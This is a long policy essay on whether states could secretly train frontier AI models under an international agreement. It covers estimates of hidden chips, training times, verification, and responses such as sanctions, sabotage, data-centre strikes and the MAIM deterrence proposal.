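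AI could reduce the number of people who know about a secret project. Leading companies are trying to automate AI research, and Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would still need people to lead it and to build and run its data centre, but perhaps not hundreds of engineers.

A tip would also need checking, and it took about three years to confirm what Fordow was. The chemical weapons treaty allows faster checks in principle. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no country has ever demanded one.

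## How far a hidden AI project could get: the AI 2040 estimate and its critics

The most detailed published estimate of what a state could do with hidden AI chips comes from *Plan A* (2026), the main storyline of the AI Futures Project's AI 2040 scenario. The AI Futures Project is a small American research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. In *Plan A*, the United States and China agree at the end of the 2020s to slow AI development shortly before it would have produced superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040. *Plan A* recommends this course but doesn't predict that governments will adopt it. Because neither government trusts the other in the scenario, *Plan A* estimates how far China could get by cheating.

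### How many chips could go missing

AI 2040 estimates that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80% interval, so the estimate allows a one in five chance that the true figure lies outside it.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median estimate is 1.5 million, which doesn't account for the chance that someone discovers the project. The AI Futures Project told readers who commented on the scenario that the hidden project in the story has about 500,000.

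These percentages are small because most chips sit in very large data centres or appear in manufacturers' sales records. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, puts the share of chips that the two governments could trace at 98.5%. The authors also assume that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently.

"Unambiguous evidence" is a high standard. American agencies watched Fordow and al-Kibar for two or three years before they had such evidence, so the United States might suspect a hidden AI project long before it could prove that one existed.

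### Fourteen years or two months

Without a deal, the companies in the scenario would reach superintelligence in about 2031. One reader calculated that the hidden Chinese project would not get there until about 2044, and asked why a year of the companies' work would take the project more than ten. The reply was that the project would have far fewer chips. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research and development, roughly 200 times as many as the hidden project had.

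Their best guess is that a project with a tenth of the computing power would progress about six times more slowly at this stage, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with R times less computing power than its rivals would be slower by a factor of:

slowdown = 6^(log10 R)

For R = 200 the slowdown is about 62, so the hidden project would need about 62 years to match a year of open progress, or 18 to 120 years using the ends of the interval. But the open companies would not pool their chips, and compared with a leader that had a quarter of them, the hidden project's slowdown would be about 21. The scenario's figure of 13 or 14 years is even shorter, presumably because the hidden project can use research that others publish. The formula also applies the authors' guess about a tenfold cut to a much larger one. It helps explain why they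 expect a hidden project to take more than a decade, but it can't give a reliable date.

Members of the AI 2040 team had different intuitions about hidden projects while writing, and they still describe their uncertainty as substantial. Much of it comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo said that a hidden project would pose little threat within a couple of years but could do a great deal over decades.

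The 2044 date also assumes that nobody finds the project once it has its chips. AI 2040 says others would very likely find a project that large, although it is less certain of this than of its other reasons for confidence.

The same chips could finish a single training run much sooner. These times assume 40% utilisation, as before:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Place in the estimate | Run of 10^27 FLOP | Run of 10^28 FLOP |
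|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | Low end of the range | 145 days | 4 years |
| 500,000 | The scenario's hidden project | 58 days | 19 months |
| 1.5 million | Median | 19 days | 6 months |
| 2.8 million | High end of the range | 10 days | 3½ months |

A run of 10^27 FLOP uses twice as much compute as Grok 4's training run. Frontier runs will probably be larger by 2029, so the table includes 10^28 FLOP. The shortest times are probably underestimates, because adding chips eventually stops speeding up a run.

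With 500,000 chips, a state could finish a very large model in two months but would need about fourteen years to reach superintelligence. A training run produces one model, whereas gaining a decisive advantage would take many runs with many experiments between them, and rivals would be improving their own models meanwhile. The difference is like that between making a first bomb and building a larger arsenal than anyone else.

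### Which finish matters

The finish that matters depends on what governments want an agreement to prevent:

| Purpose of the agreement | What counts as finishing | Time with 500,000 hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| To keep a particular dangerous ability from existing | One model with that ability | Perhaps weeks or months |
| To keep rivals level while both continue | A lead that the others cannot close | More than a decade, on the AI Futures Project's estimate |
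| To halt the frontier for everyone | The first model clearly beyond the halted frontier | Months if a larger run is enough, years if it takes new research |

Plan A is mainly meant to keep rivals level. The permitted companies keep improving their models under a ceiling that both governments raise together, so legal models would soon match a single illegal one. Nobody would be catching up during a complete halt, so a single successful run could put the hidden project ahead.

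If a hidden project needs 13 years, responses as slow as those to the Syrian reactor and Fordow would arrive in time. Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor between six and seven years after construction began. At Fordow, about ten years passed between the probable start of construction and the first limits that stopped enrichment. The responses to Natanz and the Soviet biological programme would have come too late, because they took about fifteen and twenty years respectively.

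If a hidden project needed only 58 days of training, none of those responses would have been fast enough. A government that took six months to respond, as Israel did in 2007, would have to discover the project about four months before training started.

### When the hidden project can read everyone's research

Under Plan A, AI companies have to publish how they train their models so that outsiders can spot dangerous work. A hidden project could use the same publications, and several readers objected that it would get nearly every new idea without doing the research itself.

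The authors reply that chips don't spread the way ideas do. In their plan, permitted AI improves mainly because companies get more computing power, while regulators hold back better algorithms. Publication also helps slow algorithmic progress, since a company has less reason to pay for a discovery that its competitors can copy at once. But a reader who had interviewed one of the authors reported that the author conceded regulation would have to do most of the slowing.

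Another reader doubted that regulation of this kind could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. In his example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method that made its model subtly smarter. A small American agency spends months working out what happened, and by then companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method. He had much more confidence in governments' ability to control chips and the machines that make them, because those are physical objects.

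His doubts seem reasonable, because a new algorithm can be a few lines of code. But a hidden project would not benefit from everything it read. Scher cites a finding that several of the most important past improvements work differently at large and small scales. Developers also report that many ideas that work well in small experiments fall short in large ones. A project with few chips might therefore copy a method and gain less from it, or waste months testing ideas that fail.

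Keeping research secret would not solve the problem either. One reader wanted governments to restrict publication and station American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another pointed out that both governments would then know about any very efficient algorithm, and each could run it secretly.

A hidden project might also steal a finished model's weights, or train its own model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. The AI Futures Project assumes that governments will eventually agree on whether they can prevent weight theft, and it still wants better ways to limit what a project can gain from distillation. If either defence failed, a hidden project could match the permitted models without finishing a frontier training run of its own.

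### The same model for less computing

Better algorithms also shorten the final stage. Epoch AI's assumption, used earlier for the longest useful run, was that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 each year. A run that would take 290 days today then takes:

time after t years = 290 days ÷ 3^t

| Years from now | Run of the same ability on the same chips |
|---|---|
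| 0 | 290 days |
| 1 | 97 days |
| 2 | 32 days |

After two years, the run would take 73 days if yearly gains were twofold, the low end of Epoch's range, and 8 days if they were sixfold, the high end. On the central assumption, the length of the run would fall below six months within about five months. After that, a response as slow as Israel's could not stop the run even if someone discovered it on the first day.

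A state could use the gains to reduce the number of chips it has to hide instead of finishing sooner. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes 290 days on 100,000 H100s. After about two years and one month, 10,000 H100s could produce an equally capable model in the same time. Outsiders have trouble finding data centres below roughly that size.

A limit fixed in FLOP would therefore permit more capable models every year. Governments would have to cut a limit of 10^27 FLOP to about 10^26 within roughly two years to keep the same ability out of reach. Alexander thinks this sets a deadline for any such agreement. Once someone can train a dangerous model on computers like those a university owns, governments can no longer check that nobody is doing it.

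Steady gains give governments time to adjust, but a sudden discovery might not. One reader estimated that 1.5 million H100-equivalents perform at least 1.5 million times as much computation as a human brain. If someone found an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a brain, a hidden project would already have more than enough chips to use it.

AI 2040 considers discoveries that large rare and sees no reason its plan would make one more likely. Estimates of the brain's computation also vary enormously. Still, such a discovery would invalidate the reasoning behind the 2044 date, which assumes that chips are scarce.

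### A limit set far below the danger

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, proposes a wide safety margin. In 2025, Scher and others at MIRI drafted an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Few people think a model trained with that much computation is dangerous. The Allen Institute for AI used about that much for the main phase of training Olmo 3, while GPT-4 took about 20 times as much and Grok 4 about 500 times as much.

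With a limit this low, a state that breaks it would still need much more computation to train a dangerous model. Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous at 10^27 FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would cross MIRI's limit within days but take about eight years to reach 10^27, so inspectors could miss the violation for years and still catch it before the model became dangerous. With 500,000 H100s, a state would cross the limit in under an hour and a half and reach 10^27 in 58 days. A low limit therefore protects much better against small hidden sites than against large ones, and governments would still have to keep track of the world's chips.

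Better algorithms would also shrink this gap. If they improve threefold each year, a thousandfold gap would close in about 6.3 years, because 3^6.3 is roughly 1,000. Closing it would take about ten years at twofold yearly gains and less than four at sixfold gains.

For this reason, MIRI's draft restricts research as well as chips. Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier AI research would reduce the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If algorithms then improved by a factor of only 1.5 each year, the thousandfold gap would take about seventeen years to close.

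Inspectors would have trouble enforcing those restrictions because much useful research needs only a handful of chips. But they would have relatively few people to watch, as Scher estimates that the researchers who matter at the frontier number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that a state training one frontier model on linked ordinary computers, instead of in data centres, would need 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, far too many to enlist secretly. The largest successful run on scattered machines has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. If frontier scale means Grok 4, 0.1% is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or half of MIRI's limit. Scattered computers are therefore a minor worry under a loose limit, but become a more serious one as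 the limit tightens.

MIRI's low limit, meant to give early warning, would also outlaw many harmless models. A non-profit group like the Allen Institute could not train a successor much larger than Olmo 3. Cochran criticized the IAEA's significant quantities for the opposite problem, saying they were too large to give early warning.

### When AI systems do the research

A hidden project might make up for its small staff by having AI systems do the research. Scher thinks AI systems may be doing all AI research by the time an agreement takes effect, although humans were still important to it in 2026. He points out that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, particularly small systems that run on ordinary computers. But he adds that inspectors could monitor AI systems more closely than they could monitor people, with fewer legal and moral objections. Inspectors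 can only monitor systems they know about, so this would do little against a hidden project.

A hidden project would be short of computing power for experiments, so AIs doing its research would help most by choosing experiments well. If they needed half as much computing power as human experts to learn the same things, the project's 500,000 chips would go as far as a million. But the AIs would have to share those chips with the experiments. Permitted companies could also use equally good AIs for research, so the hidden project would not catch up with them.

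Kokotajlo made a broader version of this argument to 80,000 Hours. He said that if you believe a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years with a tiny share of the world's chips, you should expect that companies working openly could get there within months. Anyone who fears hidden projects that much should be even more alarmed by AI development without an agreement.

That is a good argument for having an agreement, but it is less reassuring once governments have signed one. The open companies would be under a ceiling, so their greater speed would help only if someone discovered the hidden project and governments let the companies go faster. If nobody discovered it, a two-year hidden project would finish first, no matter how quickly the open companies could have done the same work.

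Scher notes that analysts also disagree about how much a shortage of computing power would slow automated research. If automated researchers can make large advances by thinking harder about a few small experiments, the AI Futures Project's slowdown factor is too high and a hidden project could finish years earlier.

### A deal signed too late

The AI 2040 estimate depends heavily on when the deal begins. In the scenario, the two governments agree to it about a year before AI could fully take over the coding in AI research. AI 2040 treats a deal after that point as much more worrying, and a deal well before it as less worrying.

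This is partly because little work would be left. In the scenario, the hidden project takes 13 or 14 years to do what the open companies would have done in about one year. If that ratio held, a hidden project would need a little over three years to finish after a deal signed three months before the open companies would have reached superintelligence. North Korea fitted out its centrifuge plant quickly for much the same reason.

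A late deal would also leave more chips to hide. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count, 0.1–1.4% would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000. The same percentages of the scenario's 200 million would be roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. A state that saw negotiations coming could also start diverting chips more than a year in advance, and doing so before the deal would not break any agreement.

### More permitted chips, or none

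Plan A lets permitted computing power grow very quickly so that any hidden share matters less. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks this creates a worse danger. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he points out that permitted computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. He assumes each tenfold increase would make AI progress about five times faster once the limits are gone.

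If the deal collapsed in 2033, companies could make a year's worth of progress in about two weeks (365 ÷ 5^2). In 2040, it might take a day or less (365 ÷ 5^4). Davidson's concern is the AI version of breakout, while the hidden project is a sneak-out, and reducing one risk can increase the other.

Under the AI 2040 plan, each side could destroy the other's new chips if the deal failed. Davidson's alternative would let software improve and limit chips instead, and Kokotajlo called it a very reasonable plan. But it would give a hidden project better algorithms and leave the permitted companies with a smaller advantage in chips.

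*AI 2040* estimates a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years, a figure Friedman cites in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. A hidden project that needed 13 years would therefore have about an even chance of outlasting the agreement, after which its government could move the work into the open.

Some readers of the scenario would rather have governments destroy many existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the specialised machines inside those factories. One supporter expects that rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, so there would be time to negotiate another agreement if the first failed.

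Kokotajlo thinks a hidden project with 100,000 chips would gain little advantage over the enormous data centres Plan A permits, but might gain a large one if everyone else had given up their data centres. By 2040 the project might also have made its algorithms 10 to 100 times more efficient. Its 100,000 chips could then do the work of 1 to 10 million chips using 2030 methods, which might bring it within a few years of fully automating AI research.

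The supporter replied that most chips probably break after about five years, and that a hidden project could not easily replace them if the factories were gone. He put the chance that spies would discover the project at more than 70%, and expected that governments willing to destroy their own chip industry would bomb the project. He added that a hidden AI would have to construct factories before it could build robots and weapons, and others would notice the construction. Under Plan A, by contrast, a government could move its secret AI onto large data centres and use robots that already existed.

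Kokotajlo concluded that it was not obvious which approach was safer. If the main fear is that one state will overpower the others, dismantling the industry has an advantage, because a clever AI with no factories or robots would need years to build an army. That advantage disappears if a single model could do enormous harm without an army, for example by helping someone design a deadly virus.

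## What could follow exposure, and how quickly

A government that learned of a hidden AI project in time would still have to decide what to do. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, examined the same problem in arms control in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?". Governments were then discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate was about how to catch cheats. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes his warning that the likelihood of detection won't deter a country that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

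### Why a state might cheat even if it expected discovery

Iklé, who had already written a RAND study on the subject, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), divided military responses into restorative and punitive measures. Restorative measures bring back the balance that would have existed without the agreement, while punitive measures leave the violator worse off than that. A state that expects only restorative measures would see cheating as "heads you lose, tails we're even", in Iklé's words, because it risks little.

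Some simple algebra extends his argument to late responses. Suppose a finished model is worth G to the state that trains it, others discover the run with probability p, and punishment costs the state L:

| Response to discovery | Average gain from cheating | Punishment needed to deter, if p is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the run, with no punishment | (1 − p)G | None is planned, so cheating still pays |
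| Stops the run and punishes the state | (1 − p)G − pL | More than 0.11G |
| Punishes the state after it has finished | G − pL | More than 1.11G |

If the chance of discovery is 90%, a late punishment must be ten times as severe as a timely one to deter the state. No government could measure G or L accurately, but a slow response clearly requires the threat of a much harsher punishment.

Iklé gave several political reasons to expect a slow or weak response. The injured country may care more about its long-term policies than about a past violation. World opinion would be little help because people forget quickly. International organisations could keep up the pressure, but a violator could exploit their weaknesses. Countries that respond must make what he called a "double sacrifice" by spending more on defence and risking a new arms race. Their public must also find the evidence authoritative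 and impartial.

Forty years later, Roberts thought governments had better tools, including more experience with sanctions. But many allies had come to distrust American evidence, partly because the United States had bombed a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory and failed to persuade critics that the factory was making weapons. Countries also had little interest in punishing violations that didn't threaten them. Middle Eastern governments showed little concern about North Korea's nuclear programme, and East Asian governments showed little about Iraq's.

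Both problems could be worse for AI. The evidence might be a power reading, a batch of missing chips or one engineer's account, and the accused government could say its data centre was only answering customers' questions. Countries that relied on its AI services might prefer to believe it.

### How long each response might take

The times below run from exposure. Where no good precedent exists, they are judgements.

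| Response | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Private demand | Days to deliver, but more than two years before Russia ordered an end to the Soviet biological programme | Precedent |
| Inspection | One month at Fordow, six at Natanz, never if the state refuses | Precedent |
| Sanctions | Four days against Iraq in 1990, nine months after Fordow's exposure, over four years after Natanz's | Precedent |
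| Chip cut-off | Days to weeks to order if the main suppliers agree, years to take full effect | Judgement |
| Resuming one's own training | Weeks to months if data centres are ready | Judgement |
| Cyber sabotage | Days if hackers already have access, months or longer if not | Judgement |
| Physical attack | About a day if forces are ready, six months at al-Kibar | Precedent |

Suppose a state uses 500,000 hidden H100s for a run of 10^27 FLOP. At the 40% utilisation assumed throughout, the run would take 58 days. If other governments discovered it on day 20 and inspectors arrived as fast as they did at Fordow, they would get there on day 50. That would leave eight days to establish what the chips were doing, agree on a response and carry it out.

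Sanctions can come quickly when the violation is obvious. In 1990, the UN Security Council imposed a trade embargo on Iraq four days after it invaded Kuwait, but the embargo did not make Iraq withdraw. A state that expected to finish training its model within weeks could continue under sanctions until it was done.

Cutting off chip supplies would barely affect the run, because the state already has the chips it needs. Even if a fifth of them failed every year, the state would lose only about 3% in 58 days. But a project that needed more than a decade would wear out most of its chips before it finished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years.

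Other governments could also resume their own training, which is the AI equivalent of a restorative measure. The largest known data centre could complete a run of this size in about 41 days. That might be enough if the agreement was meant to keep rivals level, but if it was meant to prevent such models from existing, a second run would add another one. Governments that had dismantled their data centres would not have this option.

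### Sabotage that only delays

Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, is the usual precedent for cyber sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers who discover tampering in a training run can also go back to the last good copy of the model.

If sabotage destroys a share f of the chips when a share d of the run is complete, and the developers have saved their progress, the run takes:

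new length = planned length × (d + (1 − d) ÷ (1 − f))

For the 58-day run, an attack at the halfway point would have these effects:

| Chips destroyed | New length of the run | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 62 days | 4 days |
| 50% | 87 days | 29 days |
| 90% | 319 days | 261 days |

Sabotage on Stuxnet's scale would delay the run by less than a week. This estimate excludes the time needed to find the fault and regain confidence in the system, which could be longer than the delay. A month's delay could still help if governments used it to prepare stronger action. MIRI reports that players in tabletop exercises often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the work but never halted it.

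### Physical attack and the Gulf data centres

Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another had landed near a third site in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The sites suffered structural damage and lost power, and firefighting caused water damage.

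Cloud companies usually divide a region into several separate sites, so that the others can take over if one fails. The strikes knocked out two of the three sites in the Emirates at once, so the standard backup plans failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026).

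The attacks show that a country with drones ready can put large data centres out of action within about a day of deciding to. A large cluster can't run without power and cooling, so an attacker doesn't have to destroy every chip. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds that stronger buildings, underground halls and air defences are expensive and may not keep out a sustained swarm of cheap drones.

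But Iran knew where these sites were, and it was already at war. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Nobody was trying to stop a training run, so the attacks provide no evidence about how long they would have delayed one. Engineers could restart the surviving chips after restoring power or moving them to another building.

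The sites were also in countries without nuclear weapons, as were the nuclear facilities that Israel and the United States bombed in Iraq, Syria and Iran. The states most able to train a frontier model in secret include China and the United States, which could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

One precedent for a violation by a nuclear-armed state is the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, one of the four cases in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*. The United States spotted the radar by satellite in 1983 and accused the Soviet Union of breaking the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The United States never bombed the radar, and the Soviet government agreed to dismantle it in 1989, six years after its discovery.

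The political scientist James Fearon thinks nuclear weapons should also make an attack seem less necessary. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even a large lead in AI would not let a country safely invade a rival with well-protected nuclear forces. If governments believed him, they could respond more slowly to a rival that was getting ahead. His argument is less reassuring about engineered diseases, which he considers one of the greater dangers of advanced AI.

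### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Governments could respond faster if they prepared beforehand and told their rivals what to expect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a version of this called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group; Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's AI chief.

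Under MAIM, if a state tries to gain sole control of overwhelmingly powerful AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might begin with covert interference in training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues thought physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. They expected the threat alone to discourage a bid for dominance and to give states leverage to demand inspections.

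Hendrycks and colleagues think states would behave this way even without a treaty, because none could tolerate a rival with overwhelming power or one that lost control of its AI. To make the situation more stable, they recommend that governments explain their likely responses in advance and build data centres away from cities.

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals threaten to sabotage an AI project before it is finished, whereas mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. MAIM therefore works only if the warning margin is positive, which requires rivals to notice the project and recognise it as dangerous early enough to sabotage it.

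Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could reliably recognize a rival's bid for superintelligence. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he imagines American officials seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service, mistaking this for such a bid and ordering sabotage. They could also miss a real breakthrough if it came from better algorithms, which outsiders can see little sign of. Arnold points out that American officials said the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model had surprised them in January 2025.

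Spying to check on a rival's progress can look like spying to steal its research. Arnold worries that fear of a sudden breakthrough would push each side to attack first. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, stresses in his chapter of the book by Kreps and colleagues that what leaders believe may matter more than how accurate the evidence is.

MIRI objects to the trigger for sabotage. Hendrycks's main example is a huge group of AI systems doing AI research without human help, but companies are automating research gradually. A state could keep taking small steps, none of which seems serious enough to justify an attack. MIRI also finds the argument about inspections circular, because states need inspections to see when someone has crossed the line but are supposed to get those inspections by threatening to punish anyone who crosses it.

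In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats a more practical objection from RAND researchers, who argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to a plan for halting a whole country's AI industry. It applies less to one hidden data centre that others have located, although bombing even one site in a nuclear-armed country could start a war.

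Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also think the trigger can stay somewhat vague. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and rivals seem reluctant to test that threshold.

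A threat can probably work without a precise trigger, but a vague trigger doesn't help a government that has misread the evidence. The estimate of months or years also covers the whole path to superintelligence, whereas a single large run could take 58 days. MAIM therefore seems better suited to deterring a long, visible campaign for dominance than one secret run.

MIRI proposes applying the rules earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. A state would then break the rules while still preparing for a training run, so its preparation time would count toward the warning margin. But governments would have to restrict many chips that nobody meant to misuse.

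RAND's researchers prefer to make countries more resilient. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with no single moment that calls for an attack. He suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep up with each other's progress and strengthen their defences against AI-related threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience over slowing AI down.

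Stronger defences would help even against a model that nobody detected in time. But Mazarr also wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure so that an enemy can't destroy it. If two countries did this while trying to enforce a limit on training, their inspectors would have a much harder job.

Governments could also agree on part of their response before anyone cheats. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes an agreement that defines a serious breach and what follows. This would save the weeks that officials might otherwise spend choosing a response, as Bush's did over the Syrian reactor. Governments would still have to believe the evidence and be willing to accept the consequences of acting.

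### What an attack can undo once training ends

Bombing a data centre may not destroy the model trained there. Trinity Large, the open model described earlier, has 400 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on one portable drive. A government that destroyed the data centre a day after training ended could not be sure it had destroyed every copy.

Bomb material and AI models are both portable, but only lost bomb material has to be made again, because a state that loses one copy of a model can use another.

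Developers also save copies of a model during training, so a partly trained model may survive an attack. If a run of 10^27 FLOP were attacked at 80% completion, 2 × 10^26 FLOP would remain. A state that had saved its progress and had 100,000 H100s elsewhere could finish in 58 days. With only 10,000 it would need about 19 months, so destroying the main data centre could still delay the run considerably.

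A finished model also needs chips to run on. Consider a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters that uses 100 billion of them for each token:

- At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 2,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 chips could just hold the model. Suppose a working system needs 40.
- Producing a token takes roughly two operations for each parameter used, or 2 × 10^11 in total. At 10% of its peak speed, an H100 could produce about 500 tokens a second.
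- If an AI worker produces 50 tokens a second, each chip can support about ten workers.

| H100s available | AI workers running at once |
|---|---|
| 40 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 500,000 | 5 million |

These figures depend on the model and the task. But if a state had trained the model to run millions of AI researchers or soldiers, losing 98% of its 500,000 chips would leave it with only 100,000 workers. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that a country's power would depend on how many chips its AI could run on. Sanctions and chip cut-offs are too slow to stop a 58-day run, but they could therefore limit what the state did with the model over the following years.

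The number of chips matters much less if the state wants only a few dangerous answers, such as help designing a virus. Outsiders would have almost no chance of finding a site with forty H100s. A state that expected an attack might also move its chips. Brookings notes that H100s are portable enough to smuggle.

A finished model could also deter an attack, as North Korea's bombs do. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that a state that reached superintelligence first could prevent its rivals from striking. A less capable model would not protect its owner this way, so other governments could still attack the chips it ran on. But before attacking, they would need to be more confident about what the model could do than anyone outside the project is likely to be.
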